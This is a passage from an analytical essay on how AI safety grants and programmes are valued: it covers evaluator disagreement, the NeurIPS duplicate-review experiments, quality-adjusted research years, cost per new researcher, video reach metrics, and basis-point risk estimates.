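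All six intervals include the values from 48 to 54, but the evaluators agree less than this suggests. The widest interval covers four orders of magnitude and would overlap with almost any opinion. Two others, 48 to 90 and −16 to 54, overlap only between 48 and 54. The first evaluator was fairly sure that the grant provided about half the total value or more, while the second thought it might have done harm. Some of the data also contain errors. One participant's final interval for the fellowship programme ran from 250 to 320, even though their median was 35.

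It is hard to say how much the discussion changed participants' views, because Sempere accidentally collected means before it and medians after it. If "0.1 to 1,000" describes a lognormal distribution, its median is 10 and its mean is about 500. A participant with that view could have reported 500 in the first round and 10 in the second without changing their mind.

The estimates probably converged partly because they became better informed and partly because of social pressure. People may have learned relevant facts from each other or deferred to whoever knew most about a grant, but they may also have wanted to avoid standing out. One participant attributed the later agreement to common sense and to people moving points between grants. Sempere had also given everyone the same briefing, which included some of his own opinions, so even the first estimates were not fully independent. He considers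 the convergence a weak positive sign of accuracy and suggests checking it by having a separate group value the same grants.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. According to Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026), these two experiments are still the only direct measurements of how often a conference's decision would change if different people reviewed the same paper.

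The larger experiment, in 2021, covered 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees reached different decisions on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. About half (50.6%) of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Many of the disagreements were close calls. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if a rejection and an ordinary acceptance count as consistent whenever at least one committee had marked its verdict as borderline.

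The results in 2014 were similar, with the two committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence, who organised that experiment, note in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that committees deciding at random would have agreed on 23.5% of the papers they accepted, while the real ones agreed on about half. Huang estimates from public scores that two committees at ICLR, a similar conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend.

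Discussion did little to bring the two NeurIPS committees together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Reviewers within a committee do move towards each other, and Huang cites a study of ICLR in which disagreement between a paper's reviewers fell by about 9–10% after the authors had replied. But if agreement within a group meant the group was getting closer to the truth, two groups discussing the same paper should have come noticeably closer to each other. This is a reason to discount the agreement among Sempere's participants, although they started with less information than a reviewer who has read the paper, and so may have had more to learn from each other.

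A correlation between committees also overstates the agreement between individuals, because averaging removes some of the noise. If each reviewer's errors are independent, the correlation between two groups of k reviewers is

r = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two individual reviewers. NeurIPS papers usually had four reviewers in 2021, so a correlation of 0.575 between committees implies that ρ is only about 0.25. With judges of this quality, two panels of six would correlate at about 0.67, and it would take panels of about 27 to reach 0.9. Nobody has assembled a panel that large to value alignment research, and the question is harder. A conference reviewer judges the quality of a paper, while someone estimating its counterfactual value must also guess who will use the result and who else would have found it.

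Reviewers agreed least about the best papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the papers each committee chose for talks and other special attention, about 3% of the total. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common. These choices partly reflect how broad a paper's appeal is, not just its quality. Still, if most of the value of research comes from a few outstanding results, as Sempere's participants believed, then funders most need to identify outstanding work, which is where these reviewers disagreed most.

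### Fifty blog readers

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and makes grants himself, put similar questions to a larger group in 2024. In *Open Thread 343* he invited readers familiar with AI grantmaking, alignment or policy to fill in a survey that took about 15 minutes. He kept 50 of the 61 responses, excluding the rest mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension question. The respondents were self-selected readers of one blog.

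In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, Alexander asked respondents to value various things in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which trains new researchers under experienced mentors. He used this unit instead of dollars because respondents control very different amounts of money. One of the things they valued was $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker, and the median answer implies that one researcher is worth $125,000.

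Readers worked out what some of the other medians imply. The table converts their ratios to the base unit.

| Item | Worth in new technical researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good video explainer | 2 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| Improving a big company's safety orientation by 5 percentage points | 20 |
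| Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points | 65 |

These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no respondent would accept the ratios between them. They also don't show how widely the answers varied. Alexander warns that the $125,000 comes from "a wide range of estimates" and recommends using the results only as a very rough starting point. One commenter said that even the people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher might differ in impact by more than four orders of magnitude.

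The last row caused the most argument. One commenter found it extremely implausible that 32.5 good video explainers should be worth about as much as a 5% improvement in the AI policy of the US government, which can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million and seem influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might well achieve such an improvement.

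A third commenter thought "5%" was too badly defined to argue about. If it meant raising the government's competence on AI risk by a twentieth, the videos would, in the commenter's view, easily do that, because the present level is close to zero. The survey did define it, and one copy of the results preserves the definition. Respondents were to imagine the range of possible US policies, from worst to best by their own standards, and suppose that the centre of the range moved from the 50th percentile to the 55th. After reading this, the commenter still preferred the videos, but now because policies at those two percentiles didn't seem very different. Respondents had to judge for themselves how large a real-world change this was, so someone who expected it to decide whether a country passes a licensing law would give a much higher answer.

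The answers were more than noise, however. A commenter analysed the responses, leaving out two questions that Alexander had added partway through, and found coherent clusters. People who valued one policy item or think tank highly tended to value the others highly too, and the same was true of outreach and of technical work. The commenter took this as evidence that the answers meant something, but didn't claim that they were right. Professional background doesn't seem to explain the differences, since the results barely changed when Alexander separated people with policy experience from people with technical experience.

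### Why the answers differ

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. In the experiment with nine grants, Sempere didn't specify clearly whether a grant that achieved nothing should count as zero or, because the money could have been used elsewhere, as a loss. In Alexander's survey, "creating" a researcher might have meant retraining someone who was already qualified, or everything that had made them a good candidate. One commenter calculated that $100,000 per researcher was four or five times what it costs to add a person to a MATS cohort. That would make the programme look like a bargain if only the retraining counts, but it might not if the earlier training counts too, because other people paid for that. Ambiguities like these can have large effects, as with the invented paper at the start, which was worth anywhere from 2 to 100 units depending on what was being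 valued and what would have happened otherwise.

Missing facts account for more of the disagreement. A judge might change their opinion of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* on learning that only 5% of buyers had read the book, or that 40% of it was false, to use one commenter's hypothetical examples. One of the six judges of the documents said they had very little intuition about a work's impact without thinking deeply about it, because so much depends on specific events, such as whether a report led a particular funder to make a better decision. Judges can share such facts, and the commenter suggested having them discuss their largest disagreements and then answer again. But better information may not be enough. Co-authors know their own papers well, yet when NeurIPS asked them to rank papers they had written together, Beygelzimer and colleagues report that they disagreed about a third of the time.

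People also have different views of AI risk. Someone who thinks that methods developed on today's models will fail on much more capable ones will see little value in most experimental work, however well researchers do it. Someone who expects those methods to carry over, or to help in building better ones, may prefer that work to theory. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* bases its choice between technical research and policy partly on the fact that even experts can't agree on which alignment research is promising. Discussing individual grants doesn't resolve disagreements of this kind, and the clusters in Alexander's survey look like an example. Averaging the estimates is a poor response, because it can produce a value that none of the judges believes.

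The rest of the disagreement is noise, and there is a lot of it. Someone whose own estimates of the same thing differ by a factor of 12 will sometimes differ from a colleague by as much, even if the two have the same opinions. None of the three exercises measured how much of the spread came from each source. To find out, an organiser could ask the same people the same questions a few weeks apart to measure the noise, then share facts and definitions and ask again. Any remaining disagreement would mostly reflect different views.

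### Whether an hour is enough

One objection to all three exercises is that the participants spent too little time thinking about their answers. One to two hours for 15 documents is four to eight minutes each, and two to three hours for nine grants is 13 to 20 minutes each. Sempere agrees that people would probably have been more consistent with more time, and for important decisions he recommends modelling in detail how a project is supposed to have its effect.

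But many real grant decisions may not get much more time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants for work on existential risk, paid out 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund's payout report gives an acceptance rate of 37.4%, which implies about 870 applications, or 55 a month. Six people wrote the report, and if they had divided the applications equally, each would have handled about nine a month. One of them, Linchuan Zhang, had also judged the 15 documents. These figures don't show how long anyone spent on an application, but they make long investigations unlikely for most of them. Alexander instead passed on several AI alignment applications, writing in *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) that he had been unable to fully evaluate them.

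The reply is weaker for large grants, which can justify weeks of investigation. Grantmakers also have an easier task in one respect, because they only need to decide whether an application is good enough to fund. They can correctly approve it without knowing whether it is worth 10 or 1,000 times the minimum.

More time may not produce agreement. The 2021 NeurIPS review took four months and included written replies from authors and discussions among reviewers, but a second committee would have replaced half the accepted papers. Adding independent judges might help more than having a few deliberate for longer, but it takes up more people's time. Sempere estimates that the exercise on nine grants took 20 to 40 hours of people's time in total, or roughly three to five hours per grant.

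Volunteers could supply some of that labour. In 2026, grantmaking.ai launched a public repository of AI safety projects seeking money, where anyone can contribute evaluations. It also launched a $1 million funding round, which Alexander announced in *Open Thread 441*. If evaluators can read earlier reviews before writing their own, their agreement will be as hard to interpret as the agreement among Sempere's participants after an hour's discussion. Collecting each person's estimate before showing them anyone else's would avoid this with almost no extra work.

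## Counting quality-adjusted research years

None of these judges had to show how they reached their numbers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models of seven programmes that might bring people into AI safety research, with every step explained and the code included. Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and run the model again. Several of the programmes were the Center's own, including the one that scored highest.

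### From a working year to a QARY

One quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their career, working today on adversarial robustness. That topic is about making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. The models convert all other research into this unit with a formula that follows each participant for 60 years:

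QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × S × A × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

| Factor | Meaning | Values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| L, labour | Share of a full working year spent on research | 0 to 1 |
| S, scientist-equivalence | Worth of an hour by this type of researcher, relative to a scientist | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| A, ability | Relative to the average machine learning researcher | Usually about 1 |
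| R, relevance | Worth of the topic, relative to adversarial robustness | 0 to 100 |
| P, productivity | Relative to the person's peak | About 0.5 halfway through a PhD |
| D, time discount | Worth of research in year t, relative to today | 0.8ᵗ |
| K, staying | Probability of still being in AI research | Falls over time |

A programme's benefit is its counterfactual value, measured in QARYs.

The simplest example is a programme that spends $100,000 on 100 average scientists, all of whom would otherwise work on topics irrelevant to safety for 60 years. The programme permanently moves 1% of their research to adversarial robustness. With no discounting, each scientist produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 additional QARYs, so the programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

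### A $5,200 social event

The NeurIPS ML Safety Social was a gathering at the conference that ran the two-committee experiments. The modellers began with the simple example and replaced its assumptions one stage at a time.

| Stage | What changes | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 100 people at $1,000 each | 60 | 600 |
| Cost and participants | About 300 people at $17 each | 180 | 34,000 |
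| Type of researcher | The average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists | 400 | 77,000 |
| Topic | The lasting shift in relevance is 0.05, not 0.01 | 2,100 | 394,000 |
| Time | Discounting, productivity and people leaving AI | 150 | 29,000 |

The largest increase comes from the low cost per person, which is the best-documented input. The next largest comes from professors, the only people who count for more than 1. The modellers then assume that attending makes a person's research slightly and permanently more relevant. Discounting at 20% a year shrinks 60 years of research to the equivalent of about 4.5, which is enough to explain nearly all of the last drop. The result can be reproduced as 300 people × 2.2 × 0.05 × 4.5 years, or about 150 QARYs.

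That is half a QARY per attendee, or about 1,000 hours of an average scientist's work on adversarial robustness. The Center counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee, and it had only a rough estimate of how many did.

A reader who went through the code found that the average relevance of an attendee's research rises from 0.206 to 0.257, and thought this 25% increase was surprisingly large for a social. The reader also noticed that the code seems to divide the total shift among 400 attendees, although the model's expected attendance is about 312.

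The percentage makes the assumption look bolder than it is, because the starting point is so low. A rise of 0.05 would require only one or two of the 300 attendees to move permanently from an irrelevant topic to one with a weight of 10, and a party could plausibly cause that. But nobody could detect such a small effect by following the attendees, since more than one or two of them would probably change topics anyway.

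### What the ranking rests on

The models also cover a workshop at NeurIPS and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition. Trojans are hidden behaviours that somebody plants in an AI model and can set off with a trigger. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the same method to four programmes for students. For comparison, the modellers added the option of paying a talented scientist for one year, or a talented PhD student for five, to work on trojans.

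| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funded scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funded PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
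| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social was more cost-effective than the workshop mostly because it cost about $15 per participant instead of $200. (The Center's $15 differs from the $17 above because of rounding and uncertain attendance.) The workshop was more cost-effective than the challenge mostly because of the weights for different types of researcher. It was 1.7 times as cost-effective before the modellers applied the weights and 9 times as cost-effective afterwards, because professors came to the workshop and engineers entered the challenge.

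Under these weights, an hour of a professor's time is worth 100 hours of a PhD student's. In the comments on the student programmes, a defender of the models argued that scientists probably have more than ten times as many citations as PhD students, and that few PhD students become scientists. This supports a large gap, but citations also accumulate with age. If a professor counts for 10 because of the students in their lab, the model counts some of the same work twice when those students also attend.

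The topic weights matter even more. The Center gives trojans a weight of 10 and power aversion, which concerns AI systems that avoid seeking power, a weight of 100. A hypothetical prize for power aversion, with $15,000 less to spend than the trojans prize, yields 490 QARYs instead of 26. The Center acknowledges that switching between two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a programme's estimated impact by a factor of more than 1,000. The evaluators in Sempere's experiments disagreed about the value of research by similar amounts. The QARY puts much of this disagreement into a single factor, where people can see it, but doesn't avoid it.

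The funded scientist's 84 QARYs are an ability of 10 multiplied by a relevance of 10, reduced slightly for discounting and productivity. The PhD student's calculation starts from the same 100 but gives only about 5 QARYs a year, because the student counts as a tenth of a scientist and is about half as productive as at their peak. Over five years, with discounting, the total is 8.7. One reader looked for the ability of 10 in the published code and found only parameter files that set everyone's ability to 1.

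The comparison also favours events over salaries. The modellers assume that a few hours at a social event influence a career for decades, while five years of paid work on trojans have no effect once the funding ends. If the PhD student kept working on trojans for life, the years after graduation would add 10 × 10 × 0.67 × 1.47, or about 98 QARYs, using the Center's weights and ignoring productivity and the chance of leaving AI. Here 0.67 is the expected scientist-equivalence of a PhD graduate, and 1.47 is the discounted number of years. The grant would then yield about 430 QARYs per $1 million instead of 35, and would rank above the Trojan Detection Challenge. Most students won't stay on trojans for life, but the modellers had no evidence that the lasting effect is zero.

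The social would still rank far above any salary, because its assumed effect would have to be about 170 times smaller for a funded scientist to match it. But a funder can't buy 29,000 QARYs for $1 million, because that would take about 190 such socials. The actual social produced 150 QARYs, less than two funded scientists would produce.

The figures are also averages, so they don't show what additional money would achieve. The Center estimated that the workshop would still yield 250 QARYs if it spent $75,000 less on awards. That $75,000 therefore added only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average.

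### Research now or later

At an annual discount rate of 20%, research loses about half its value for every three years it is delayed. If an undergraduate will finish a PhD in eight years, a year of their research at that point is worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 of a research year today, so one research year now is worth about six then.

The Center justifies the rate by noting that new machine learning subfields often grow exponentially at first, and that one more person matters much more in a field of 3 researchers than in a field of 300. It suggests that the study of neural networks' internal workings might have had 20% more researchers in 2023 if it had started a year earlier. The Center also considers a rate of 30% plausible, especially if advanced AI arrives soon. At that rate, one research year now is worth about 17 research years eight years from now.

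Other people think the best safety research has to wait for more advanced AI models and better concepts. Someone who considers research 20% *more* valuable with each year of delay would count a year of research done eight years from now as 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3 years of research today. The two views' estimates of the value of the same undergraduate's future work differ by a factor of about 26.

The discount rate barely affects the comparison between the three professional programmes (the social, the workshop and the challenge), because they all try to influence research straight away, but it matters much more for the student programmes. Discounting and the other adjustments for time reduced the estimates for the professional programmes by a factor of about 14, compared with about 50 for the undergraduate stipends and about 70 for the Atlas Fellowship. A very high rate makes the student group the best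 of the four student programmes, because some of its members are already doing PhDs, while a very low rate makes it joint last.

But a constant percentage can't represent every view about timing. Someone who thinks the important decisions about AI will be made within five years should count research in year four at nearly full value and research in year eight at almost nothing.

### Guesses that anyone can inspect

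The Center did not go as far as estimating basis points of existential risk, partly because research years are easier to estimate from data. Organisers also get feedback on research years sooner, since they can check the next year how many participants have changed topic.

In practice, the Center had little such data. It asked people who knew the programmes what participants worked on before and after, multiplied their answers by its own topic weights, and adjusted the results for consistency. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, it assumed that scientists, professors and PhD students already spent half their time on relevant trojans research, with a weight of 10, and half on topics with a weight of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It also assumed that the challenge would move about 2% of the less relevant half to trojans, raising the average to 5.15. The Center said this was "not a robust" method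 for estimating such an important parameter, and recommended comparing participants' publications with those of a control group in future.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of its assumptions as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought". The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their program, so the modellers tried to err on the side of optimism. Atlas still ranked last, but the model ignores its aims besides technical safety research.

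One reader objected that he couldn't tell where the practitioners' numbers came from or why they believed them. He argued that the models might help the Center turn its intuitions into decisions, but that outsiders learned little from them beyond the intuitions. The Center replied that the ranking of the professional programmes doesn't depend much on these numbers, because the assumed shifts in topic differ by a factor of only about 2, while cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20 and average scientist-equivalence by a factor of about 7.

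The reader was not persuaded, because the ranking would change if workshops converted 100 times as many people as socials. He was right that the Center's reply is circular, since the factor of 2 between the shifts comes from practitioners' guesses.

The Center said the models should "support" decisions, "not determine" them, and that it would not drop a programme just because it scored badly. It listed several things the models leave out, such as interactions between programmes and effects that appear only once a field reaches a certain size. For example, a social may work only because somebody has already paid scientists to do research that the guests want to hear about, in which case some of the credit for the social's 150 QARYs belongs to the funders of those scientists.

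### Dollars per new researcher

A simpler approach is to count the people who become researchers because of a programme. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024) of the consultancy Arb Research did this for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor. They looked up the careers of 101 participants in three past camps. After the camp, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting the camp project. Some of the 21 already had research experience in related fields. Without them, 8 of the 101 participants, or 7.9%, had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

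A survey produced both higher and lower figures. Only 24 people answered, about a tenth of all participants. Four said the camp had been pivotal. That is 17% of respondents, but 1.6% of all participants if it was pivotal for nobody else. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. They combined this with the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 for a year with about 100 participants.

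| Annual budget | 5% become researchers | 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

Their summary gives $12,000–30,000, the middle two figures, but the true range is wider. With only 8 conversions among 101 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. At the survey's rate of 1.6%, the cost would be $37,500 to nearly $190,000.

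For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 for a year of training in AI safety, and about $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work. The camp looks like good value beside these figures if its graduates are good and the field needs people more than money. If money is scarcer, each new researcher also takes a salary that could have gone to someone else. Holton and Yagudin didn't measure the quality of the new researchers' work.

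The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp. Both also took part in Sempere's experiments. Holton, who investigated independently, gave Leech as an example of a typical researcher the camp had produced.

Commenters tried to convert the result into QARYs, but the figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and produces 10 QARYs, the camp yields 333 QARYs per $1 million, about as many as the undergraduate stipends. But at a 20% discount rate, ten years of work are worth only about 4.5, and perhaps only half the recruits become scientists, while engineers add almost nothing to the total. Those adjustments reduce the figure to 75. If the recruits also need three years to get started, it falls to about 38, close to the figure for the funded PhD student.

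### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

Better data on what happens to participants would improve both kinds of estimate. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), the evaluator Laura Thomas-Walters reports on what 17 programmes had published. They include AI Safety Camp and MATS, whose graduates were the unit in Alexander's survey. By her count, funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes.

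| What the programme has published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Outcomes for any comparison group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

The programmes publish outcomes, such as the share of alumni who work in AI safety, but these don't show what the alumni would have done otherwise. In a survey that 46% of MATS alumni answered, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. People with that much motivation might well have entered the field anyway. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on more than 600 profiles of fellowship alumni, which could show how many stay in the field after one, two or three years. Clay has asked others to find out how many would have entered it without a fellowship,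 but according to Thomas-Walters, nobody has done so.

She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Sempere rated such a natural experiment unlikely to happen, but she points out that programmes already have numerical scores and contact details for the people they rejected. Much of the information about later jobs and publications is also public. If 60% of those just above the cut-off and 45% of those just below it were working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme could claim an effect of 15 percentage points instead of the 60% it would advertise today.

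A study would need about 170 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for another programme and 12 to 16 for a third, so she recommends pooling several programmes.

Some organisers replied that the people near the cut-off are the wrong ones to study. One, who has worked on the training programme ML4Good, said it runs mostly for the best three participants in a group of 15, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Her design would show whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, which funders often need to know, but not whether the programme should exist.

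Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. That aim should make the programme easier to evaluate, because time to a first job is easy to observe for both groups. He also opposed selecting participants at random, because mentors volunteer to work with the best applicants and human-level AI may be only a few years away. But a study of past applicants wouldn't require any programme to change who it admits.

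Comparing applicants would still not show whether a graduate took a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. If so, the field has gained nobody, though the programme may have saved the employer some time. Neither the QARY formula nor the cost per new researcher accounts for this. The omission matters more when qualified applicants are plentiful. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers.

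### Minutes of attention

Videos can reach millions of people, most of whom will never do research, so they need a different unit. Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund and the grantmaker Marcus Abramovitch proposed one, the quality-adjusted viewer minute. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, calculate it as

views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

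The audience factor is 1 for a random sample of humanity and could reach a billion if the US president were the only viewer. Fidelity covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, relative to an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. Alignment measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. It runs from −1 to 1, so an evaluator can count some work as harmful, which the topic weights above don't allow.

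Chen and Abramovitch found that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the global average income to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 24 after adjusting for its American audience, excluding the cost of making the video. But the estimates depend heavily on the adjustments. Miles's videos got roughly 32 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and the weight for his audience multiplied that by 12.

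Other people can at least check views and costs. One creator responded that the table had overstated his costs threefold and badly understated his viewing figures, so his score should have been 389 per dollar instead of 18. He also wrote that viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not the 33% that Chen and Abramovitch had assumed for channels without data, and that some podcasts had bought part of their audience through advertising. Errors like these are straightforward to correct, but it is harder to settle his complaint that Miles's audience should not count for three times as much as that of Rational Animations, another channel.

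*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025) argues that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Some people told Abramovitch that they have careers in AI safety partly because of Miles. He estimated that Miles's channel had cost about $1 million over ten years. AI Safety Camp spends $12,000–30,000 per new researcher, so the videos would have to produce 33 to 83 researchers to match it on that measure alone, but nobody has counted how many they produced.

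### Research by AI agents

The QARY is a unit of human labour, but AI agents now do part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much they contribute at the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

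An hour of a researcher's time can therefore produce very different amounts of work, depending on how many agents the researcher can afford. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $5.75 million, more than 11 times what the Center for AI Safety budgeted for a scientist's year. The QARY formula includes the researcher's ability, seniority and age, but not their computing budget.

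Adding the agents' hours to the researchers' would not solve the problem. OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered. Agents could have their own weight, like the 0.1 for engineers, but it would have to differ by task. EconoTimes gives their success rate as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves AI models to users. The weight would also soon be out of date, since their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% in the seven months to October.

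## Estimating risk reduced per dollar

A funder who knows that a grant buys 50 QARYs still doesn't know whether the research will make a catastrophe less likely, which is the purpose of the grant. Some evaluators therefore estimate the reduction in existential risk itself, usually in basis points, and compare it with the cost. They can multiply the probabilities of the steps by which the research would reduce risk, divide the whole field's achievements by its spending, or assign a value to an intermediate goal and estimate how far the money advances it.

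### Multiplying the steps

In his write-up of the experiment with nine grants, Sempere tried the first method on the Oxford grant that Researcher 4 had valued so highly. The money went to GovAI, a centre that studies how governments and companies should manage AI. GovAI had published an account of how its work was meant to help, which included placing people where they could put safety strategies into practice. Sempere turned this into a few quick guesses:

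- There is a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, before 2030.
- If so, there is a 30% chance that it happens in Britain.
- If it happens in Britain, there is a 90% chance that the builder is DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.
- In that case, GovAI raises the chance that things go well from 50% to 55%.

The risk removed is the product of the first three probabilities and the improvement of 5 percentage points:

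0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

That is 0.16%, or 16 basis points. Sempere printed 0.081%, half that. He probably also multiplied by the initial 50%, which the step from 50% to 55% already accounts for.

He then replaced the guesses with ranges, which the program treats as lognormal. If the steps are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so anyone can check the result by hand.

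| Step | Single guess | 90% interval | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.4% |
| In Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| By DeepMind | 90% | 80% to 100% | 90% |
| Improvement in the odds | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.7 points |
| Product | 16 basis points | | 5.6 basis points |

Sempere's code also cuts off probabilities above 100%, which lowers the answer to about 5.2 basis points, or 0.052%. He wrote 0.52%, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. A few lines later, he gives the figure as 0.72%.

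Sempere reported that using ranges had made the estimate about six times higher, and he wasn't surprised by a difference of that size. With these slips corrected, the ranges make it about a third as high, mainly because he had become less optimistic about the improvement in the odds by the time he wrote down a range for it.

Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds after the corrections. At a price of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, which he took from another forecaster, 5.2 basis points would be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, far more than GovAI's budget. The weak point is the 5-point improvement. He based it mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, GovAI's former leader, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He thought a better estimate could be anything from under 0.5 points to more than 5, and at 0.5 points the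 original 16 basis points become 1.6. The result calculated from the ranges is at least as uncertain, with a median of about 1 basis point and a 90% interval from roughly 0.06 to 20.

The calculation also covers only one path. A complete estimate would add others, such as the good GovAI might do if an American company builds AGI, or if DeepMind builds it in 2035. But Sempere likes the method because people can examine and challenge each step. For example, anyone with a calculator can find the errors above, but nobody can check the 71 points that Researcher 4 gave the same grant.

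### Dividing up a whole field

For SoGive, Sempere worked in the other direction. He estimated how much existential risk the whole AI safety community had removed so far and what it had cost, using these 90% intervals:

- The community had reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- It contained 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each person cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- The average career so far had lasted 3 to 7 years.

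With the geometric mean of each range, about 1,700 people at $102,000 a year for 4.6 years cost roughly $810 million and removed 14 basis points, or about $57 million per basis point. Sempere's simulation gave a 90% interval of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $27 million. (The median differs from the hand calculation because he didn't make every range lognormal.)

Most of that spread comes from the first input, for which Sempere had almost no evidence. He reasoned that the reduction wasn't completely insignificant, so it must be above 0.01%, and that it was definitely below 5%, so 2% seemed a reasonable upper limit. For the number of people, a 2022 count had found the equivalent of 100 to 800 working full time on AI safety, but he went up to 10,000 to allow for later growth and for useful research that goes by other names. SoGive's editors suspected that the community had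 removed more risk than he allowed, with fewer people and much shorter careers, which would lower the cost of a basis point. They also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it.

His summary table contains a much stranger number, a mean cost of $94 billion per basis point, which comes from averaging dollars per basis point instead of basis points per dollar. Suppose $10 million is equally likely to remove 10 basis points or 0.01. The cost per basis point is then either $1 million or $1 billion, for an average of about $500 million. But the funder can expect to remove about 5 basis points, at $2 million each. The average cost is so much higher because nearly all of it comes from the case where the money removes 0.01 basis points, which adds almost nothing to the expected reduction.

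A funder should therefore average basis points per dollar. On that measure, Sempere's mean is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. He says he often uses beta distributions for probabilities. If he used one for the risk reduction, the true mean cost is infinite, and the $94 billion only reflects how close to zero the computer's random draws came.

### The next dollar

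These estimates are all averages over everything the community has done, and the next researcher will probably add less than the average. One way to allow for this is to assume that each doubling of total effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. Hazem used this method in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) to decide whether to go into the field after university. The model's figure of 5% per doubling comes from a comment on an earlier estimate, which suggested 5–10%, and Hazem found no measurement to replace it.

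If Q is the effort so far, in researcher-years, and d is the share of risk removed by a doubling, then a small addition ΔQ removes approximately

remaining risk × [−ln(1 − d) / ln 2] × ΔQ / Q

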